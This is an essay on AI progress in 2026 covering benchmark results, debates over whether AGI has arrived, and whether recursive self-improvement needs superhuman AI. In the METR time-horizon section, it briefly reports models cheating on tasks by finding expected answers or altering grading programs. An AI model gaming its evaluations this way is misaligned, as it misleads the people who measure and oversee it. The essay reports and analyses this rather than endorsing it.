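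People disagree about which score to use. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model can run under the same conditions. The 99.9% is better for comparing Astra with people, because people playing the game also remember what they were just thinking. OpenAI's table, however, lists Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Astra's score has the footnote about OpenAI's harness, so part of the gap may come from the harness. Even so, Astra's 62.7% is eight times Sol's score.

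With its memory intact, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The result matters because critics had long said that AI systems perform well only on problems like those in their training data, and these worlds were new to the model. But the worlds are closed and follow fixed rules, which is why ARC Prize does not regard the score as proof of AGI. A new employee also has to work out unstated rules, but some of those rules change, and many depend on what other people want.

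### Ordinary work

Much office work consists of operating a computer, and models now do a lot of it well. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a version of OSWorld 2.1, which tests this skill, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5%. Both scores include partial credit, so they overstate how often the models complete whole tasks. For example, an agent that gets nine of the ten steps in booking a flight right but picks the wrong date earns 90%, although the traveller can't use the ticket. If an agent failed one step in every ten-step task, it would score 90% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. An employer who wants to hand over whole tasks needs to know the full-completion rate, which can't be worked out from the partial-credit score.

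Reliability is a related problem. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions in one test of financial analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The questions require finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that was right 91% of the time would get about this score (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). A person with that accuracy might seem very good at the job, but would still make too many mistakes for a report in which every figure must be correct.

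The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring finished work. It tests AI systems on projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, such as designs, animations and data analysis. Evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as acceptable as the professional's. Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3% of projects, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The newest model still falls short on most projects, but the score more than doubled with a single release, so the gap probably won't last long.

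The human standard in this test is also quite high, because a specialist in the relevant field did each project. The freelancer who produced a good animation probably couldn't have produced the architectural drawings. Fable 5.2 does worse than the specialists as a team, but it may well complete more of the projects than any one of them would.

Other tests of office work give similar results. The best model still fails a large part of AutomationBench, which checks whether a model can carry out a multi-step business process. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, has the highest score, at 56.3%.

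Evidence about physical work is weaker still, because most of it comes from simulations. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test that Anthropic ran itself, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. A real kitchen has slippery plates, poor light and drawers that stick, and a simulation includes these only if somebody has programmed them. These scores are therefore not enough to answer LeCun's objection about driving.

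Fable 5.2 worked with the circuit-board company Diode to design a voice-assistant hub, a speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet. Mediasat reports that all three worked without electrical modifications. This shows that a model can do much of an engineer's thinking about physical objects without being able to handle them.

People also get better at a job by doing it for months, and it isn't clear that any AI system does this well. OpenAI gave Astra a way to keep notes on long coding jobs and search its earlier work, so it can look up why a repair failed last week. That helps with facts that can be written down, but an experienced employee has also learned things that are hard to put in a note, such as which warning signs matter or how much detail a particular client wants. Neither Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 nor OpenAI's for Astra includes a test of whether a system improves over weeks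 at one job. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning, but only within a short game.

Writing is the weakness readers can most easily judge for themselves. Mowshowitz wrote in late November that AI systems remain "remarkably bad at it". The journalist Kelsey Piper ran a more careful test, reproduced on thezvi. She chose an obscure detective novel that the models could not recite, gave them the events leading up to a scene, and asked them to predict what came next. The models wrote better when asked to predict than when asked to write, because the word "write" seemed to bring out their mannerisms. This suggests that some of the weakness is habit rather than lack of ability. Piper found Astra by far the best at the writing itself, while Dan Hendrycks, who led the ten-domain definition of AGI, praised Gemini 4 Neon's prose. There is no agreed way to score good prose, so the evidence consists of such judgements,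 and they differ.

### How long a task can a model finish?

These scores are on different scales, and developers stop using a benchmark once models get nearly everything right. METR wanted a measure that would keep working as models improved, so it measured tasks by how long they take people. Researchers first time skilled people on each task. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR finds the task length at which it succeeds on 50% of attempts, called its 50% time horizon. This is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

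Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how the first version of the time-horizon measure, from 2025, combined three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks took a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest gave human experts about eight hours to make progress. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, GPT-4 reached about five minutes, and the best Claude model of early 2025 reached about 50 minutes. These figures are now out of date, but they show that the measure became popular because it put six years of very different models on one scale.

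The tasks are much tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, and hardly any require dealing with other people. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A model with a horizon of ten hours on these tasks could therefore fail at a ten-hour office assignment where the instructions are vague and only a colleague knows much of the necessary information.

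The measure also has a ceiling, because METR can't observe where a model begins to fail without tasks that are long enough. Suppose the longest tasks available take eight hours and a model completes 80% of them, odds of 4 to 1. If its odds halve each time task length doubles, they fall to 2 to 1 at 16 hours and to even at 32 hours, so its horizon is 32 hours. If its odds halve only when task length quadruples, its horizon is 128 hours. The model's results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about longer tasks, which it never attempted. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

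Cheating makes the estimate even less stable. A model can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by finding the expected answer in a file or altering the grading program. Suppose the model with 80% success cheated on 30 of every 100 tasks. If METR counts those attempts as failures, the model's success rate falls to 50% and its horizon falls from 32 hours to eight. The effect can be much larger in practice. METR's estimate for one model was 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how it scored the cheating. An employer can't infer from either number how the model would do on an 11-hour job without cheating, because an attempt in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have succeeded honestly.

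Companies fill the gap with demonstrations. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build an operating system from an empty folder, and it coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. The system starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage and a login screen. A person working alone would need far longer than 16 hours to build it, so the demonstration shows that models can finish some very long projects. But measuring a time horizon requires a success rate over many tasks, which can't be calculated from one success that a company chose to publish.

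### How a score can mislead

Nearly every benchmark score depends on more than the model being tested, and the two ARC-AGI-3 results are an extreme case. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a score as the product of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring method, and suggests that small changes to any of these would reorder the top five on most benchmarks. In Google's results, Gemini 4 Neon scored 12.8% on the coding test SWE-sweep with a simple standard harness and 39.0% with Google's own.

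Companies can report different scores for the same model on the same test. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, while Anthropic gives it 68.1%. The difference affects whether GPT-6.2 Astra appears to be ahead of Fable 5.2, which scores 74.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a new record on this test for GPT-6.2 Astra, 9 points above its predecessor. Adding 9 points to OpenAI's earlier figure gives 73.6%, just below Fable 5.2's score, while adding them to Anthropic's figure gives 77.1%, clearly above it.

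Comparisons can also leave out part of the test for one model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional tasks. IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which Fable's safeguards or settings had passed the work to a fallback model. If those nine were unusually hard or easy, the comparison would be unfair to one of the models.

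Some test questions have wrong answers in the answer key. If the key is wrong for 10 of a test's 100 questions, a system that answers everything correctly will score 90%, and people may conclude that it still has something to learn. A system that scores 95% must have given at least five of the key's wrong answers. Unless those errors are easy to make, it has probably seen the test before. thezvi reports that Epoch AI has begun publishing reviews of benchmarks and has found severe problems in some common ones.

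Training on test problems inflates scores, and OpenAI's results on ExploitBench are a clear example. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have encountered these old flaws in training, so it built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

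The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. But the original test understated the difference between the models. Astra did about a quarter better than Sol on the old flaws and was seven times as successful on the new ones. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test. It was reasonable to distrust the perfect score, but these results show that Astra could do more than repeat what it had seen.

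Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure is relevant if somebody can easily tell which attempt worked; otherwise, the relevant standard is the five-out-of-five rule in the financial test.

### A jagged profile

Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.2 and its predecessor on the same tests, which shows how unevenly one step forward changes a model.

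| What the test measures | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics in simulation (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 37.3 |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 28.6 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 23.4 |
| Business processes (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 20.0 |
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 16.7 |
| Expert questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 65.6% | 74.2% | 8.6 |
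| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1, partial credit) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 5.8 |

The lowest scores rose much more than the highest, so a list of things AI can't do goes out of date quickly. Part of the difference is unavoidable, since a score of 83.5% can rise by only 16.5 points. The table doesn't show which abilities are weakest compared with people, because the tests have no common scale. A typical adult would do badly on the hard academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but would probably find it easy to do by hand the tasks that RoboDojo Sim gives a simulated robot. By human standards, 74.2% on the first test could therefore be an extraordinary result, while 64.9% on the second could be a poor one.

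AI systems have uneven abilities partly because some answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning relies on such checks, and a model can also use them while it works. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of proving a small step in an argument, and it tries 50 times. If the attempts are independent, it has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once, and the proof checker Lean will identify the attempt that worked. A model that is often wrong can therefore still produce a correct proof. It can't produce a dependable set of logos this way, because a designer who receives 50 of them has no such program and must look through them.

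This explanation fits the results in mathematics and in finding software flaws, as well as the complaints about prose. It doesn't explain why Fable 5.2 still gets less than half of the marks on FrontierCode 2.0, since computers can check a great deal of code. The accuracy of the model's confidence estimates also varies. When Fable 5.2 names the author of an anonymous text with a stated confidence of 25% or more, it is right 87% of the time, according to thezvi, so its estimates on this task are far too low.

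thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of a biological research exercise in which people had 16 hours to work on a difficult problem with Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions than another version of the same underlying model. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. In another, about rare earths, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days.

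Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. The participants did about three weeks' work in two days, but they could not rely on the model to identify which of its ideas were new.

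## Has human-level intelligence already been reached?

An uneven record like this can support either answer, and the most detailed argument for "yes" came out before most of the record existed. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in Nature in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues from computer science, linguistics and data science answered that it does and called the evidence clear (Chen, Belkin et al., 2026).

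### The argument for yes

They start from the premise that a system with general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They judge how much is enough by clear cases rather than an exact threshold. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it multiplies.

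They don't require perfection, mastery of every task or superhuman ability, which no individual has, and they don't require a model to think like a human, Erika Johnson reports for the University of California. Chen told her that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too", referring to large language models. They are therefore comparing a model with one person. A good lawyer who can't solve a differential equation still has general intelligence, so a similar gap shouldn't disqualify a model.

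The evidence falls into three tiers. The lowest is the literacy and adequate conversation needed to pass the Turing test. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues held that the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, which is more than anyone requires of a person before calling them intelligent. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably reaches the third, although a mathematician guided the work.

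The last step in the argument is to infer intelligence from performance. People judge whether others understand something from what they say and do, without examining their brains. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means believing the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. If a student solves new problems in algebra, history and law, the best explanation is that she is intelligent, and the commentary applies the same rule to machines.

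Noema's earlier essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* relied on less evidence. It compared the first capable language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

### Can behaviour show intelligence?

In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin accepted the rule but not the conclusion drawn from it. He argued that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including how the thing came about. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if he knew that many people had spent years making objects that only look like fruit. Engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence from a model than from a person.

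Maudlin also used an old counterexample, a table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up replies in this table would talk as well as a person, but it wouldn't be intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of every 20-word sequence would need 10,000²⁰ entries, or 10⁸⁰, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin grants that nobody could build such a table, but he correctly says it still shows that good output and intelligence are different things. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being so large. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needed to show.

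Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objected that using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular. This is a good objection to conversation as evidence, because developers train models to sound like people and judges then find that they do, but a poor one to a formal proof, which has to pass a proof checker rather than convince a reader. Salvaggio himself treats code differently from other writing because it either runs or doesn't.

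He also argued that a model's apparent powers lie in language and in the reader who interprets it. The Riemann proof counts against this. Alpöge says some of Claude's arguments were beyond his own command of the mathematics. If so, he can't have read them into the text.

Edward Feser, another philosopher, thinks there is no inference to make. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he compares AI to stage magic. However good the trick, the audience knows from the magician's methods that it only simulates magic. He argues that computers can likewise only simulate intelligence, because they process symbols by their physical form and not by their meaning. He also finds the definition in the Nature article circular, because a "cognitive" task usually just means one that requires intelligence.

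No result from late 2026 weakens Feser's main argument, because the argument doesn't imply that machines will fail at any particular task. A reader of his blog asked him to name something computers could never do because they lack intelligence. Without an answer, the argument has little bearing on self-improvement. A magician who pretends to saw a woman in half leaves her whole, but a machine that "simulates" proving a theorem produces a proof that other people can check and use. A machine can also write training code that makes training faster, regardless of what it understands.

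### Bodies, errors, learning and models of the world

Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't diminish his intelligence. Will Conner, also writing on Daily Nous, replies that the critics require an intelligent system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, as Hawking did all his life, rather than to have limbs.

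GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 weakened Conner's reply, because the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar game worlds from the effects of its own moves. The result doesn't affect Daniel Story's reply on the same page, which is that if general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the radio alien could be highly intelligent without meeting the definition.

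Another objection is that language models confidently state falsehoods, which developers call hallucination. The commentary answers that people also have false memories and biases, and nobody denies that they are intelligent. But people often know when they are unsure. One commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers are weak, while a model's errors are unpredictable.

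Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe a 2025 experiment on this difference. People and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. The evidence from newer models is mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 is underconfident when it identifies who wrote anonymous texts, but Claude Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of its own ideas in biology.

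The commentary is less convincing on learning. Children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This reply holds if intelligence is what a system can do, but not if it is efficiency in acquiring skills, as François Chollet defines it. Speed of learning also matters whenever the task changes. A player who needs ten years to master chess would never do so if the rules changed every five.

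ARC Prize had expected efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. It had about 500 members of the public play its games and used their median number of actions as the human baseline. With its memory intact, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than that baseline. So AI no longer always needs more practice than people to learn something new. But the games are small, and Astra had already had an enormous amount of training. Yann LeCun's example of teenagers learning to drive involves a much messier skill.

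Critics also say that a language model handles only words and has no model of the world those words describe. According to the commentary, a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. Astra now passes this test in small worlds. When ARC Prize let it write and run its own code in a maze game, it wrote one program to model the guards' patrols and another to check its predictions against what it observed. Some philosophers would deny that prediction amounts to understanding. This is Feser's objection again, and better predictions won't answer it.

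Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely more on what models could not yet do, so parts of their case are already out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks, but Fable 5.2 has since built an operating system over eight days. They also played down AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because some had stayed open through obscurity and the models had mostly recombined known techniques. The Riemann hypothesis is among the most famous problems in mathematics, so obscurity can't explain why it stayed open. Nobody fully understands its proof yet, so it might still turn out to be mostly a recombination of known techniques.

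Their point about autonomy has held up better. Models still depend heavily on people to choose problems and judge results, as Claude depended on Alpöge. Chen and colleagues had accepted that models don't form goals of their own, but argued that an oracle that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. That seems right, but such an oracle couldn't improve itself without people, because it would have to choose its own experiments.

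### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. According to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun.

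Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the *Rumors* essay, answered within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He was right that the post contained no evidence or definitions to assess.

Marcus still saw Astra as a genuine advance. In December 2025, he had called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI and said they would probably never deliver the revolution that developers promised, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, which he thought earlier language models lacked, so he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra makes and uses them. gleem quotes this reaction in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress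 Toward AGI*.

ARC Prize, whose benchmark gave OpenAI its most striking score, also declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in its benchmark test very few of those skills. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

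After the Riemann proof in November, Elon Musk went further and announced superintelligence, which LeCun disputed.

Several of these people have money at stake. TNW reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, and Huang also promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips in his post. Crusoe has been raising about $3 billion. According to Scientific American, a verified claim to AGI would change OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which has special access to OpenAI's technology until then. Huang's announcement may have had little immediate effect, however. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the market was indifferent.

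Sceptics have interests too, though smaller ones. Marcus has written books about AI and publishes a newsletter critical of the industry, and ARC Prize would need a new purpose if no test could separate machines from people. Commercial pressure can also raise the standard for human-level intelligence. Johnson reports that Chen and his co-authors blame industry leaders for demanding perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual person.

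A financial interest affects how far to trust someone's word, but it doesn't show that the person is wrong. If Huang would have announced AGI whether or not it had arrived, his announcement isn't evidence either way. The Nature commentary gives an argument whose steps anyone can check, so what its authors stand to gain matters much less.

### Who moved the goalposts?

Forrester accuses sceptics of moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse proponents of weakening it. Both complaints are partly true.

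Scientific American describes a thought experiment in which people from 1995 meet today's AI, and most would probably call it humanlike. Some sceptics seem to ask for more than they once did. Marcus helped to develop the ten-domain definition of AGI led by Dan Hendrycks, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. Forrester complains that Marcus then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. If a system scored 100% on the ten-domain scale, Marcus should accept it as AGI by that definition, even if it never made a great discovery. But GPT-5, the last system with a published score, reached only 57%, so he can reject Huang's claim without raising the standard.

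ARC Prize makes a new benchmark whenever models master the old one, but a new benchmark does not in itself change the definition of AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The criticism that it keeps redefining AGI would be stronger if a future benchmark required something that most people can't do. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, and most people would probably struggle with the latter.

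Huang is the clearest example of a proponent who lowered the standard. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said that it already could, and added, "you didn't say forever". Fortune (2026) notes that few AI researchers accept this as a definition of AGI. One popular app could briefly be worth a billion dollars, so meeting this standard requires little breadth of ability. Huang himself put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*).

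Forrester's criteria for AGI were already low when it wrote them in August 2025, a year before Astra, so it didn't lower them to fit the model. Its first stage of AGI is a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" usually means. Chen and colleagues loosen their own criteria at one point, as Story noticed. Their definition covers almost all human cognitive tasks, but their answer on embodiment leaves out those that involve movement. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, but Chen and colleagues should state the exclusion in their definition.

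Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who characterised intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition makes intelligence a matter of degree and doesn't specify where the human level lies, so it can't settle whether machines have reached it. OpenAI's charter does set a threshold, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra matched professional freelancers on only 20.8% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. If those projects are at all typical of economically valuable work, Astra is not AGI by OpenAI's definition.

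### Matching people is not surpassing them

To count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, machines must outperform people, but most arguments that AGI has arrived claim only that machines match them. These arguments succeed largely because their standard is lower. No individual can do everything, so a machine needn't either, and people make mistakes, so mistakes don't disqualify a machine. These are fair points about whether a machine belongs in the same category as a person, but they don't help show that it is better.

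A claim that machines have surpassed people in general has to include the tasks that people do better. Similarly, if a university admits anyone who passes eight out of ten exams, a student who passes eight has as much right to a place as one who passes all ten, but only comparing their results on all ten exams could show that she is the stronger student. A definition of intelligence that leaves out physical skill may be a fair test of whether a machine is intelligent, but it can't show that the machine beats people overall.

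*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related objection, that the Nature article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two terms were interchangeable. It is just as easy to slip from claiming that machines match human intelligence to claiming that they surpass it, because machines do surpass almost everyone at some tasks. Someone can consistently accept that AI has general intelligence and deny that any machine exceeds general human cognition.

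If human-level intelligence means beating the median adult, it is already hard to deny that machines have reached it for much of the work people do at a computer, though not for physical work or for learning a job over months. The denial is much easier to defend if machines must beat the best expert in every field.

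## Does the lack of conclusive evidence count against recursive self-improvement?

If the standard is the best expert in every field, it's fair to say that nobody has conclusively shown a machine to exceed general human cognition. Using this as an argument against recursive self-improvement requires inferring that no such machine exists, and then that AI can't design successively more capable AI without one. The strength of the first inference depends on how likely people were to find proof if there was any. The second is much weaker, because a machine may be good at building AI without exceeding people in general.

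### When finding nothing is evidence

Someone who looks around a kitchen and sees no dog can be sure there is no dog in it. Seeing no ants is much weaker evidence that there are no ants, because the person would almost certainly have noticed a dog but could easily have missed an ant.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. Let p be the initial probability that some system exceeds general human cognition, and let d be the probability that somebody would conclusively demonstrate this if it were true. Assume that nobody ever produces a false demonstration. The probability of finding no demonstration is then 1 − d if such a system exists and 1 if it doesn't, and Bayes' rule gives:

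probability that the system exists, given no demonstration = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 20%, such a system exists in 200 of every 1,000 situations like ours. If people would demonstrate an existing system 90% of the time, they would do so in 180 of those 200 situations and fail to in 20. There would also be no demonstration in the 800 situations without a system, so the system would exist in 20 of the 820 situations with no demonstration, or about 2.4%. If people would demonstrate it only 20% of the time, they would fail to in 160 situations, and the probability that it exists given no demonstration would be 160 ÷ 960, or about 16.7%.

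So the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is literally false, because the absence of a demonstration lowers the probability at least a little unless a demonstration was impossible. But the saying is nearly right when a demonstration was unlikely. In the second example, the chance of a demonstration was only 4% (20% of 20%). A demonstration would have raised the probability from 20% to 100%, while its absence lowers it by just over 3 points.

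The formula also rules out treating a lack of evidence as a sign that somebody is hiding something. In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, treated the absence of sabotage as confirmation that a "Fifth Column" of hidden saboteurs existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* that a Fifth Column might well delay its sabotage, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no Fifth Column. Similarly, a company might keep a superintelligence secret, but the lack of a public demonstration is even more likely if the company has no superintelligence to demonstrate.

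### How likely was a demonstration?

Nobody has measured d, but there are good reasons to think it is low for some systems. Saturated tests can't distinguish a system that equals the best specialists from one that far exceeds them. Disputed definitions lower d further, because people who define intelligence differently may never accept the same demonstration. If d were 1%, the lack of a demonstration would lower the probability only from 20% to 19.8%.

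Outsiders also can't test models that companies keep to themselves, such as the internal version of Claude behind the Riemann proof. A company would get a lot of publicity from demonstrating a superhuman system, but it might keep it secret to avoid helping competitors.

Other tests leave plenty of room for higher scores. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of professional freelancers on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. A sceptic who cites this result has direct evidence that the model did worse than people and doesn't need to argue from a lack of evidence. A better harness might raise the score, but a model that exceeded experts in general would be unlikely to fail so often. Anyone with access to such a model could test it on freelance projects, business tasks and new research problems, and would probably soon see that it was better than the experts.

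So d is probably high for released models and low for unreleased ones. Suppose the initial 20% consists of 10 points for a released system, which people would demonstrate 90% of the time, and 10 points for an unreleased one, which they would demonstrate 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 situations, 800 have no such system, 10 have a released system that nobody demonstrates, and 80 have an unreleased one that nobody demonstrates. If nobody demonstrates a system, the probability that one exists is therefore 90 ÷ 890, or about 10%. This consists of about 1 point for a released system and 9 for an unreleased one.

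Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon both came out in November 2026, so researchers have had little time to test them. If researchers still haven't found general superiority after a year of serious testing, that will be much stronger evidence against it than a few weeks without a result. Even then, it would be evidence only about these two models, not their successors.

### What a superhuman machine would imply

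Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out his argument for an intelligence explosion in two sentences and left some steps unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added one of them, that people will have designed the first such machine. In full, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
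2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than any person at designing machines.
4. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. A better designer can design a better machine.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same in turn.

If the premises of Good's argument are true, an ultraintelligent machine is sufficient for designing better machines, but the argument doesn't show that one is necessary. Anyone who has won an Olympic marathon can run ten kilometres, but so can many people who have never won one. Until an ultraintelligent machine exists, nobody can use Good's argument to conclude that an intelligence explosion will follow. However, the absence of such a machine doesn't show that less capable machines can't improve themselves.

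How much the absence matters depends on whether general superiority is necessary or only helpful. Suppose that existing AI has an 80% chance of being capable of recursive self-improvement if it includes a machine that exceeds general human cognition. If superiority is necessary, the chance without such a machine is zero. If superiority only helps, let the chance without one be 30%. Starting again from a 20% probability that such a machine exists, the overall chance that existing AI can improve itself recursively is:

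| Role of general superiority | Before the search | No demonstration, where one was 90% likely | No demonstration, where one was 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 16% | 2% | 13% |
| Helpful but not necessary | 40% | 31% | 38% |

The 80% and 30% are only illustrations. With these numbers, even the more informative search lowers the chance by less than a quarter if superiority is merely helpful, but cuts it to about an eighth if superiority is necessary. A sceptic who wants to rely on the lack of a demonstration therefore mainly has to argue that a machine must exceed people in general before it can improve AI.

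Good's argument also leaves open whether superiority is sufficient. It compares the machine with any one person, but large teams build AI systems using ideas from thousands of other researchers. A machine could be better than each of them at designing machines yet unable to match what they achieved together. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, answers a similar objection by noting that DeepMind's AlphaGo overtook Go skills that people had developed over generations. This is weak support because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while AI research often has neither.

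She gives a better answer elsewhere. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company that trained one automated researcher could run many copies of it. A thousand copies might do the work of a large team even if none was better than a good human researcher. But copies of one model may often have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so they might achieve less than a thousand different people would.

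### Could a less capable machine do it?

People have made AI more capable every year, though none of them exceeds general human cognition. A machine that matched them at research could presumably do the same, so recursive self-improvement doesn't strictly require superiority. I. J. Good expected people and machines working closely together to produce the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine existed. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in much this way, and the same kind of partnership can work on AI.

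Chalmers notes that recursive improvement needn't start at the human level. He replaces intelligence in the argument with any "self-amplifying" ability, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. His example is programming. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, and better programmers can build still better ones, programming ability could grow rapidly even if the first system isn't good at anything else.

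Such a process would improve other abilities only if they are connected to programming, directly or indirectly. A system that programs brilliantly but can't drive might still design a system that can. So an early system's weakness at ordinary human tasks doesn't imply that its successors will share it. However, Chalmers thinks people are the clearest example of a system able to amplify intelligence, and that it isn't obvious that less intelligent systems could.

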